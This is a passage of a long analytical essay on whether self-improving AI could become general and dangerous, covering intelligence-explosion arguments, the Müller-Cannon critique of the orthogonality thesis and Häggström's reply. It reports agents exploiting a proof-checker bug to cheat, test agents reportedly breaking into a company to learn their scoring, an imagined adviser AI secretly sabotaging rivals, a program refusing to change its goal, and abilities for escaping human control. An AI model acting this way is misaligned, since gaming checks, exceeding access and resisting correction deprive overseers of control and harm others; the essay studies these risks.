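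Yudkowsky supports the idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that humans then invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. He admits that his account of evolution is greatly oversimplified. The account is also evidence about general intelligence, because hominids were not improving at a single task.

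### Getting better at one thing for ever

None of the four curves shows a system becoming broader. I is a single number, so the same curve could describe a program learning to do everything or one learning only to plan routes. The routing program could improve for ever, because the best order of a longer round counts as more bits of optimisation power and rounds can be any length. A program that found the best order of 20 stops this year, 40 next year and 80 the year after would keep gaining power without learning to draft a contract.

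In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one commenter noted that improving code can be a purely abstract task, so the first good optimiser of algorithms could work on its own source code without dealing with its hardware or the outside world. The commenter added that each task has a best possible algorithm, so this kind of improvement would eventually run out. As an example of rapid growth without general intelligence, another commenter imagined a share-trading program that arranged its investments so that stopping it would ruin many powerful institutions. The program would become increasingly important without getting better at poetry or medicine.

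Whether an improvement helps with other tasks depends on what has improved. If the routing program learns which bridges to avoid, that only helps with driving. If it finds a better search method, the method might also work on school timetables or circuit boards, but someone would have to set up those problems for it. If it improves by reading its own code, working out why it is slow and rewriting it, then it can program. That is already a broad skill, and the program might use it to write software for tasks its makers never considered. This is the most likely way for self-improvement to make the program general, but it depends on how the program improves itself rather than how fast.

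Benthall argues that hacking and social manipulation both depend partly on predicting what a network or a person will do, so a general gain in prediction would help with both. He also argues that an intelligence explosion requires ability only in the domains that help a system increase its own intelligence. If he's right, a system could go through one while still fairly narrow. However, a program trained only on traffic data may forecast traffic very well and still be unable to predict which clause of a contract a supplier will reject.

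To reach stage 4, the routing program would need several things that faster improvement doesn't provide: a way of learning that works on subjects other than deliveries, information about those subjects, and a way to tell whether its attempts were any good. It would also need a reason to try, which instrumental convergence can provide, but only if the program's model is already broad enough to show that a better contract would lower the firm's costs.

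*From AGI to ASI* divides recursive self-improvement into three kinds. In the first, a system produces better code and hardware designs. In the second, it produces useful data, such as proofs, software tools or records of its own reasoning. In the third, a group of systems divide the work and specialise. The routing program could do all three and still only plan deliveries. It could speed up its code, learn from its records of past rounds, and assign some copies to the motorways and others to the city centre. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which the paper describes, became a generalist because of the variety of its training tasks. Its makers generated a very large set of different simulated tasks and repeatedly trained it on them.

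In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala reviews research on human experts that suggests why feedback matters. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become good at their work, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers tend to perform badly. One reason is that forecasters face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A self-improving program would get this kind of feedback on route planning, since the vans come back every evening, but not on persuading a bank to lend the firm money. It might therefore get better at routes for years while hardly improving at finance.

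### Do improvements get harder to find?

The "singularity hypothesis" is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't adequately supported. His main reason is that people find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. One *Summary* of his paper gives the examples of drug and agricultural research, where each unit of spending has produced less and less. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* also mentions Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad adds that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, so we should consider it unlikely until someone provides extraordinary evidence.

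When a system's design effort only equals its intelligence, its growth stays exponential only if improvements don't get harder, and becomes faster than exponential only if they get easier. In most fields, improvements seem to get harder.

But design effort might grow faster than intelligence, because a cleverer system might also earn more money and use it to run more copies of itself. Suppose effort grows as I², while resistance rises as √I. The rate of improvement is then I² ÷ √I = I^1.5, and intelligence becomes infinite at t = 2, even though every improvement is harder to find than the last. So diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion if effort grows fast enough to make up for them.

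*From AGI to ASI* makes a similar reply with real figures. It cites an estimate that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people is slow and expensive, but a company with artificial researchers could run more copies of them. The paper estimates that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. The paper says this would cost the same, but it also says that the growth rate includes higher spending on hardware, so at constant cost it would take longer. The artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments. The calculation also starts with AI that can already do research, so it doesn't show that a routing program could get that far.

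In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet expects a self-improving AI to stagnate. He argues that scientific progress has been linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. If so, resistance has risen as fast as effort, and therefore exponentially with progress, which is much steeper than the I² case. Chollet rightly rejects the number of patents as a measure of progress, because it mostly reflects how many people work in a field. But calling progress linear requires a unit of progress, just as calling it exponential does, and the right unit isn't obvious.

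Some readers of Bostrom doubted that an AI would still have easy improvements available when it reached the human level. Bostrom suggests that a system with human-level intelligence and superhuman reading speed could learn a great deal by reading the internet. One commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why it wouldn't have done that already, on the way to that level. Another replied that a less intelligent system might not be able to read at all, so there could be a sudden jump once it could, but admitted that the jump would then need explaining. The first commenter's doubt has since proved correct for language models, which developers trained on much of the internet well before anyone called them generally intelligent.

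### Limits on prediction, data and testing

Even a system that kept finding improvements might gain little from them if the world is too hard to predict. Sotala attributes this argument to Anderson and Lawrence. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow over time, so longer-range forecasts are less reliable, and extending a forecast can take exponentially more measurements. Societies may be at least as hard to predict as the weather, in which case extra intelligence would be of little use past a certain point.

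Sotala accepts that these limits are real, but replies that humans may be nowhere near them. We also can't infer from a limit how long it would take to get from below the human level to above it. This is a good reply about superhuman ability in general, but the limits would affect the routing program more in some areas than others. It might predict tomorrow's traffic almost perfectly and still be unable to predict fuel prices in five years.

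Benthall tries to show that a system can't get much better at prediction by changing only itself. He considers an ideal reasoner that starts with a prior (its initial probabilities for hypotheses) and updates it as data comes in. It could calculate more accurately until its results are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior intelligently, he says, because the prior is by definition whatever it believes before it has learned anything. Better data would help, but that has to come from outside the system.

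Benthall concludes that we needn't worry much about an intelligence explosion, though he grants that his argument isn't decisive. A ceiling on accuracy or speed matters little if the system starts far below it. A system also doesn't have to stay inside its original computer; Omohundro's robot would look for hardware and data because it needs them. But Benthall is right that a program can't learn about the world just by thinking harder, especially when it is trying to master a new subject. The stage 3 program could rewrite its code a million times and still know nothing about engines if it had no information about them.

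*From AGI to ASI* lists seven possible bottlenecks on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers may run out of good training data, money or natural resources. Today's neural networks may not be enough, research may get harder, or governments may deliberately slow development. The paper leaves the effect of each as an open question, but tentatively suggests that a data shortage might slow progress without stopping it, and that harder research may be only a minor obstacle.

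Its other two bottlenecks bear most directly on breadth. The first is the "abstraction barrier", which is that systems trained mainly on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. The paper's thought experiment is to train a modern model on a huge quantity of text that contains no science from Newton's time or later. The model seems very unlikely to reach general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. The second bottleneck is the speed of experiments. If new concepts have to come from experiments, a self-improving system can learn no faster than chemicals react or organisms grow. Large groups of such systems might get past the human level anyway, according to the paper. The abstraction barrier also wouldn't stop the routing program from reaching stage 4, because people already have the concepts that contracts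 and engines require, and the program would only need access to them.

The "evaluation problem" is that a system can't reliably improve without quick, accurate feedback on whether it's getting better. A general system needs such feedback for almost everything, including tasks no human can do. The paper describes a simulated conference where a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they couldn't stop the cheating. A routing program that wrote its own tests of contract drafting could go wrong in the same way, getting better at passing the tests while its contracts remained worthless.

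### What AI has done for AI research so far

People already use AI to improve AI. *From AGI to ASI* mentions programs that search for better neural network designs, tune the settings of training runs or help design chips. A more recent example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to computer programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved a circuit in Google's chips. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important part of the code for training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. Since Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, the system helped improve the models it runs on.

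These are the company's own figures, and the effect on training time was small. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by about two thirds a year. At that rate, the field saves 1% about every three days. One small saving doesn't show that the next will be larger, or even as large. But AlphaEvolve shows that a loop of this kind can work when an automatic test can distinguish good programs from bad ones.

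Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. The company had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

Those two findings are compatible. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly, while people took as long as usual over the other 74%, the whole job would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The real effect could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or smaller if everyone has to wait for the same experiments. The absence of a doubling doesn't show that the loop can't accelerate, because Claude's share of the work has risen quickly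 and may not stay at 26%.

There is much less evidence that self-improvement makes a narrow system general. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself but never learned anything beyond board games. Language models can write proofs, translate large programs from one programming language to another and look for security flaws, but they got most of this breadth from training on huge amounts of human writing and code. AlphaEvolve and Claude therefore had broad abilities to draw on before they were used to improve AI.

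## Does the argument for existential risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

The stage 4 routing program could do almost any task, yet its only goal would still be to lower one delivery firm's costs. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that anything could be so capable and so single-minded at once. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk roughly as follows:

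1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The argument needs both premises. A machine that nobody could control might still be harmless if anything so intelligent was bound to have good goals, and the second premise rules out that guarantee.

Müller and Cannon call the first premise the "singularity claim" and trace it to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which is about final goals. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom hedges the thesis with the words "more or less", which Müller and Cannon take to exclude only paradoxes, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

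### Where the meaning changes

In the first premise, "superintelligent" has Bostrom's usual meaning, which covers virtually all domains. Müller and Cannon call this *general intelligence* and describe it as more of the kind of intelligence humans have.

But when Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis, he said he was using "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. *Instrumental intelligence* is skill at finding means to a given goal, without judging the goal. Decision theory usually describes rational choice this way. An agent scores each possible outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. The theory gives little guidance on when the agent should change the scores. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI likewise has no way to revise the rewards it works towards.

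Müller and Cannon accept the first premise if it is about general intelligence and the second if it is about instrumental intelligence. But they argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, what holds for the instrumental kind doesn't necessarily hold for everything with the general kind. Skill at finding means might put no limits on a system's goals while some other part of general intelligence does. Similarly, strength doesn't restrict what people eat, but a strong vegetarian can't eat steak and stay a vegetarian. To rescue the argument, its supporters have to use one sense of "intelligence" in both premises, and Müller and Cannon try each in turn.

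### Would a general intelligence keep a silly goal?

Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. Müller and Cannon point out that humans can think about their goals and change them. We do this when two goals conflict and we have to decide which matters more. Someone brought up to believe that the purpose of life was counting grains of sand could think it over and stop. A machine that greatly exceeded humans in virtually every domain should also be able to think about its goals and change them.

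They consider four ways to resist this conclusion. An intelligent system might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to but never do so. It might reflect on its goals but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

This shows that general intelligence can lead to a change of goals, but not that it always does or that the new goals are better. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of the paper pointed out that generally intelligent people have devoted themselves to aims as different as proving Fermat's Last Theorem and exterminating whole peoples. They kept these aims long enough to do a great deal to pursue them.

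Müller and Cannon also make the orthogonality thesis stronger than it needs to be, by taking it to deny any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's wording only requires that combinations of intelligence and goals be possible, so a machine that thought carefully about making paperclips and decided to continue would be consistent with the thesis. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the assumption behind the risk argument more modestly, as superintelligence not implying benevolence. Refuting that assumption would require showing that every superintelligence with a harmful goal would replace it with a harmless one.

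In the LessWrong discussion, VCM, who replied on behalf of the authors and has the same initials as Müller, came close to saying what was missing when he suggested that they might be assuming that reflection on goals wouldn't produce random results. Another user answered that the results could be far from random and still terrible, for example if reflective AIs all concluded that humans were evil for having enslaved them. VCM also admitted that the authors had no theory of how goals relate to each other, and wondered whether some goal must stay fixed for a system to judge anything.

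Heylighen argues from evolution that intelligence needs values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true, but we can't infer from it which values an intelligent system will have, since what a crocodile learns also depends on what it needs.

### Would an instrumental intelligence leave the board?

The other option is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that an instrumental superintelligence is possible, despite the puzzle of how a machine could be so clever and still lack common sense (the "singularity paradox").

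Müller and Cannon then ask why such a system would be an existential risk. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are already far better than humans at their games and threaten nobody. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when it starts to take its electricity supply into account. Müller and Cannon describe this as stepping outside a "frame", the range of things a system treats as relevant. They consider this ability a mark of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

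To show the difficulty, they imagine a hugely improved Go program, "AlphaGo+++". People who fear such a machine expect it to have some thoughts but not others. The table paraphrases about half the examples.

| Thoughts it is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed not to have |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | It's more honourable to win by playing better. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I'm responsible for what I do. |
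| Controlling more of the world would help me. | Controlling the world could cause suffering and violate people's rights. |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances. | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. |

The second list also includes the thoughts that some things matter more than winning at Go and that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out that banks are relevant to Go would never work out that it should examine its goal. They think any line between the two lists is arbitrary. In the forum, VCM framed the dilemma in terms of how general a system is, arguing that it must be fairly general to threaten humanity's existence, but is then too general for the orthogonality thesis to apply.

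However, there seems to be a principled line between the two columns. Everything in the first is about how to achieve a goal, while most of the second is about whether the goal is worth achieving. Someone can search widely for means without questioning the end. A burglar planning a robbery may think about the alarm, the weather, the guard's marriage and the price of gold without considering whether to stop stealing.

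One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports the same conclusion. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier following orders, and general intelligence to the general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. This takes a much broader view than the soldier has, but it still serves the goal of winning the war, and the general never has to ask whether her side ought to win.

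According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents looked well beyond their assigned task, which counts against the idea that a system pursuing an assigned goal will stay within its task.

This evidence is only partial, because the agents ran on language models, which learn from human writing and can produce every thought in both columns. So they can't show what a purely instrumental system would do. Their task also involved breaking into computers, so attacking another computer was a much smaller step than going from a Go board to a bank robbery. And breaking into a company is very far from overpowering humanity. The incident does suggest that a system can look well beyond the expected ways of doing its task without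 replacing that task with a worthier one.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that didn't serve some goal. Until someone gives a clear example, he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as anything more than instrumental intelligence.

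He goes through Müller and Cannon's four options. A superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, because humans can. It must also act on whatever goals it has after reflecting, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve. The remaining questions are whether it would choose to reflect on its final goal and whether it would then change that goal.

Häggström regards it as an open question whether a superintelligence would consider its final goal. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. It might also find it useful to think about its final goal, as people sometimes do, but this could depend on how its makers designed it.

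He does argue that it would rarely change its final goal. A system needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another, and the only standard it has while deciding is its present goal. Suppose someone asks the stage 4 routing program to consider pursuing its drivers' welfare instead of minimising the firm's costs. It predicts that the firm will spend £2 million next year if the program keeps its present goal and £2.3 million if it switches. It therefore refuses, even though it understands the proposal perfectly.

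Häggström allows for exceptions. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, its captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maximiser gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

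*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases of this kind to distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in every environment, while in the weak version each combination only has to be possible in some environment. The captured paperclip maximiser is a counterexample to the strong version but not the weak one, since it could have kept its goal if nobody had captured it. Such cases are not very reassuring, because the machine changes its goal under pressure, without any moral insight.

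### Having a thought and accepting it

Häggström also thinks Müller and Cannon's two lists of thoughts mix two meanings of "accessible". A thought is *weakly accessible* to a system if the system can consider whether it's true, and *strongly accessible* if the system can also conclude that it's true. A superintelligence could consider anything humans can, so every thought on both lists is weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, cleverer thinkers are less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

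He applies this to the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility", other things being equal. If the Go program's only goal is to win games, "negative utility" means winning fewer of them. Killing everyone without changing the number of wins then has zero utility, so the program would reject the claim as false.

In the forum, VCM explained that by "utility" the authors had meant pleasure and the absence of pain, as Jeremy Bentham did. He added that you only have to agree that this is worth considering, and that on their interpretation the orthogonality thesis implies that a system *cannot* consider it. Other users replied that the thesis does not imply this, because a system can consider any claim without being motivated by it.

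Häggström gives a similar answer when he considers meanings of "negative utility" that don't depend on the program's goal. The Go program could work out that killing everyone would leave less pleasure in the world, or break more of the Ten Commandments, and still treat both conclusions as irrelevant to Go.

This answer is better than his first, because defining "utility" by the program's own goal has odd results. The thought that some goals are better than others, which was on the list of inaccessible thoughts, would become true for AlphaGo+++, since a machine with the goal of winning at Go will presumably win more games than one with the goal of growing tomatoes. Müller and Cannon clearly meant something else. In the second answer, he keeps the ordinary meanings of their words and denies only that agreeing with a moral claim must change what a system does.

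A weakness of Häggström's reply is that it assumes the system has one definite final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason had never been a paperclip maximiser, and that its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

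This makes a counterexample almost impossible to find, but we might then not know a system's final goal until we had seen whether the system would give that goal up. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want, while the paperclip maximiser holds steadily to its goal. But a machine might be confused too. If training gives an AI a jumble of half-formed aims, as upbringing does with people, we can't tell from his argument which of them would survive reflection.

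### What if there are moral facts?

Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might save the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would make it pointless for a system to reflect on its final goals, however intelligent it was. They object that the word "risk" would then only express the speaker's ethics, and that nobody could discuss whether human extinction was bad. Häggström, who doubts that objective moral truths exist, calls this a straw man and says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

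The other assumption is that a machine could know what was right without being motivated to do it. Kant thought that greater rationality would bring both a better understanding of morality and more motivation to act on it, while Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act. Bostrom says that Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Müller and Cannon ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be a danger. But the machine only has to lack *moral* motivation, and AlphaGo+++ could lack that and still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

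Häggström sets out three conditions that would have to hold for moral facts to stop a paperclip maximiser: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and accepts that if it holds, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails.

VCM asked in the forum whether someone could believe in objective morality and also accept the orthogonality thesis. On Häggström's analysis, they can if they reject one of the other two conditions. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly notes that only the strongest forms of moral realism would contradict the thesis. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives AI "a decent chance" of sharing human values if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones. But nobody knows for certain what those truths are, or how humans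 or machines would discover them.

Even if the Tall Order holds, humans might not survive, because the objectively true morality might require maximising pleasure. Häggström notes that Bostrom had already considered this case, in which a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best arrangement, so it would replace us. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested that humans keep the Milky Way and the machine take nearly everything else.

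Reflection can also make a well-meaning system less predictable, because if machines can reason their way out of bad goals, they may be able to abandon the good ones we give them too. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* warns that AIs that can evaluate their own values may be much harder to align and control. According to *Against Coercion*, an AI that discovered objective moral values would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to.

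Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström. As a superintelligence reflects, its goal might change until it settles on a final one. The orthogonality thesis implies that this could be almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it would always be the same one. If there were instead a moderate number of possible final goals, designers would have some choice, but they would need to give the machine an initial goal close to a good one.

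Häggström concludes that uncertainty about morality lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose you would put the risk at 10% if the Tall Order were false. If you think there is a 20% chance that it's true, and that in that case we would be completely safe, your overall estimate falls to 8%. (Häggström's own estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is in the region of 10%.)

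### The argument without the word

The philosopher David Chalmers has a test for whether people are really disagreeing or only using a word differently. Like Yudkowsky, Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, recommends banning the disputed word, but he then checks whether the two sides can still find something to disagree about. If they can't, the dispute was probably only verbal. If they can, they should discuss that instead. When each side has its own definition, Chalmers recommends replacing the word with two new ones, so here we could talk about "intelligence₁" and "intelligence₂". It is simpler to talk only about abilities and goals:

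1. There is a real chance that people will build a system that can achieve its goals in most areas of life even when people try to stop it.
2. If they do, there is a real chance that it will have, and keep, a final goal that conflicts with humanity's survival or future.
3. If it has such a goal, there is a real chance that it will pursue it far enough to kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its future.
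4. So there is some chance of an existential catastrophe.

This argument is valid. Each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened, so we can multiply the three probabilities, and the result is above zero if all of them are. No word changes its meaning, because the second step is about the same system as the first. But the result may be very small. If each step has a one-in-two chance, the chance of catastrophe is one in eight, but if each has a one-in-ten chance, it is one in a thousand.

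The first step also doesn't include the claim that humans would *certainly* lose control. One forum user had objected that few people who worry about AI believe this. VCM replied that the intended meaning was "definitely out of human control", but accepted that the argument might not need certainty, in which case it would be structured differently.

The orthogonality thesis has a much smaller role in this version. It is a claim about what is possible in principle, which isn't enough to establish a real chance of anything. It only rebuts the view that the probability in the second step is zero because such a capable system must have good goals. The rest of the case has to come from evidence about which goals developers give their systems and how those goals change.

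Müller and Cannon's two objections still apply, but now to different steps. They think a purely instrumental system would stay inside its task, which is a reason to doubt the first step, and that a general system would reconsider its goals, which is a reason to doubt the second. These are predictions about what machines would do, and Häggström makes different ones, so by Chalmers's test the dispute is more than verbal. The question of whether all intelligence is "really" instrumental does seem verbal, since none of the four steps depends on it.

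The test may not work on the word "better" in the question of whether some goals are better than others. Chalmers warns that a few words express ideas so basic that you can't state the disagreement without them. "Good" may be one of them. If so, replacing "better" with "leading to more wins at Go" changes the question, and the disagreement about moral facts is real even though neither side can put it in other words.

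### Which steps carry the weight?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already made a version of the argument that relies on power instead of intelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets it out in six premises. People will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Making safe ones will be much harder than making ones that only look attractive to use. Some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people, their power-seeking will grow until humanity is completely disempowered, and this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

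Thorstad thinks the weak point in the argument is how far an AI would go to gain power. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for existential risk needs the third claim, and he thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first.

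A slightly wrong goal may not make an AI a threat to humanity either. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous on that scale. Thorstad says that a dangerous system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. He accepts that training can go wrong, as when an agent that was supposed to minimise the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models have a good understanding of morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why.

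This is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do because, as Häggström's distinction suggests, a machine can know the right answer to a moral question and still act on something else. Thorstad's more general point, that an agent with many goals may accept limits on how it pursues any one of them, is stronger. Häggström's single-minded paperclip maximiser is a poor guide to how such an agent would behave.

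*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes two ways in which the third step could come true. A superhuman agent might cause a catastrophe just by taking power, if losing control would itself be terrible for humanity. Or it might take power and then use it to pursue a terrible final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. If its final goal were harmless, only the first would apply.

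Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this might be a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large and lasting harm that may stop short of human extinction. They deny only that the harm would come from a general superintelligence or a singularity. They also say that they may be wrong, and that the existential risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake. The restated argument doesn't mention a singularity or require general intelligence in their sense, so they disagree with it about how much damage a system could do before it could question its own goals, and what it would do once it could.

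## What makes such a system dangerous, whatever it is called?

Müller and Cannon expect that a very capable system would either stay inside its task or question its goal before it could threaten everybody. Whether they are right depends on what a system needs in order to do that much harm. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky wrote that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He argued that if a machine hacks into the internet, builds nanotechnology and wipes out humanity, calling it mechanical and therefore "not really intelligent" doesn't change the outcome.

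The last part is clearly right, because withholding a name from a machine doesn't change what it does. But the example begins with a machine that can do all this and does, so it can't help anyone recognise such a machine in advance.

Yudkowsky's claim, taken literally, is only about which concept a discussion needs. But his view that a weak optimiser couldn't do much harm or good suggests the stronger claim that an AI could affect all of humanity if, and only if, it is a powerful optimiser. If that were true, we could judge how much an AI matters from its optimisation power alone.

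### Powerful systems that need not be dangerous

Suppose a perfect Go program has 100 turns in a game, and at each turn only one of 200 legal moves keeps it winning. Random moves against the same replies would win about once in 200¹⁰⁰ games, so the win measures about 764 bits, compared with 61 for the best order of 20 delivery stops. The program reaches this score even though it changes only the positions of some stones.

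Carlsmith (2022) explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that AlphaGo makes plans and carries them out but lacks a model of the world beyond the Go board. Its plans therefore cannot involve a power station or a person.

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he meant the power to steer the future, which a game of Go hardly affects. But then we can't judge from the number of bits alone whether an optimiser is powerful in the sense that matters. We also have to know which parts of the world it can steer.

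A system might also be able to steer almost anything but have a goal that gives it no reason to, like the agent mentioned earlier that aims to disturb the world as little as possible. This isn't strictly a counterexample, because the agent could still do enormous harm, but it shows that the danger depends on a system's exact goal as well as its power. An agent that tries to cause as little change as possible can do nothing. If its goal were instead to keep the world as it is, it would have a reason to stop people, because they constantly change the world.

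An adviser that only answers questions may seem safer, but it could be either of two kinds of system that Carlsmith distinguishes. One writes an excellent business plan when asked, but isn't pursuing anything by doing so. The other chooses its answers because of what they will lead to, and Carlsmith counts it as an agent even if it can only answer questions. Both only produce text, so a user may have trouble telling which one they have.

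An adviser's power also depends on how readily people follow its advice. *Some Conceptual Highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes an AI that is "confined but effectively in control". Officially it only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, Google follows a strategic adviser until the company is too powerful for society to stop, while code that the adviser wrote secretly sabotages other people's AI projects.

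Suppose a manager must approve each of the stage 4 routing program's plans before the delivery firm carries it out. If the program proposes 300 plans in an eight-hour shift, she has 96 seconds for each. After a year without a bad plan, she may well approve them all without reading them. The program would still take no actions itself, but the firm would do whatever it proposed.

### Harm from weaker systems

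A system can also do harm without being good at many things. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) give the example of a virus that destroys a large animal by taking its cells apart to make copies of itself. The virus isn't more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It only has to get past the immune system, which is a problem in one domain. They suggest that machines could similarly be unstoppable if they copied themselves and consumed the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene.

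Sometimes a system's position matters more than its abilities. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. A machine might need even less intelligence. If a government connected its missiles directly to a program that classifies radar signals, one wrong classification could start a nuclear war, even though the program was not steering towards war or anything else.

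People can also supply what a program lacks. A program that writes convincing messages may have no aims of its own, but a fraudster can use it to steal from thousands of people. Harm can also come from many copies of a program failing at once. If 10,000 delivery firms used the stage 1 routing program and the same fault stopped every copy on the same morning, shops and hospitals would run short of supplies, even though each copy can only plan routes. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate, partly because a catastrophe might not be caused by any single unit.

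Yudkowsky's word "process" covers even economies, so he could count the fraudster and the program as one process, or all 10,000 firms, or the whole government that installed the radar program. But if we can draw the boundary around whatever caused the harm, we will nearly always find a powerful optimiser inside it. That makes the claim hard to refute, but we can no longer use it to work out which programs to worry about.

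It works better for the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, which causes a catastrophe by its own efforts while people try to stop it. Such an AI would have to be very good at steering events.

### Bostrom's six abilities

Several writers have replaced the label with a description of what a system would need. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of another chapter of Bostrom's book, lists six abilities that might be particularly important to an AI that wanted to take control of the world:

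- *Intelligence amplification*, for making itself more intelligent.
- *Strategising*, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- *Social manipulation*, for winning support and escaping human control.
- *Hacking*, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure.
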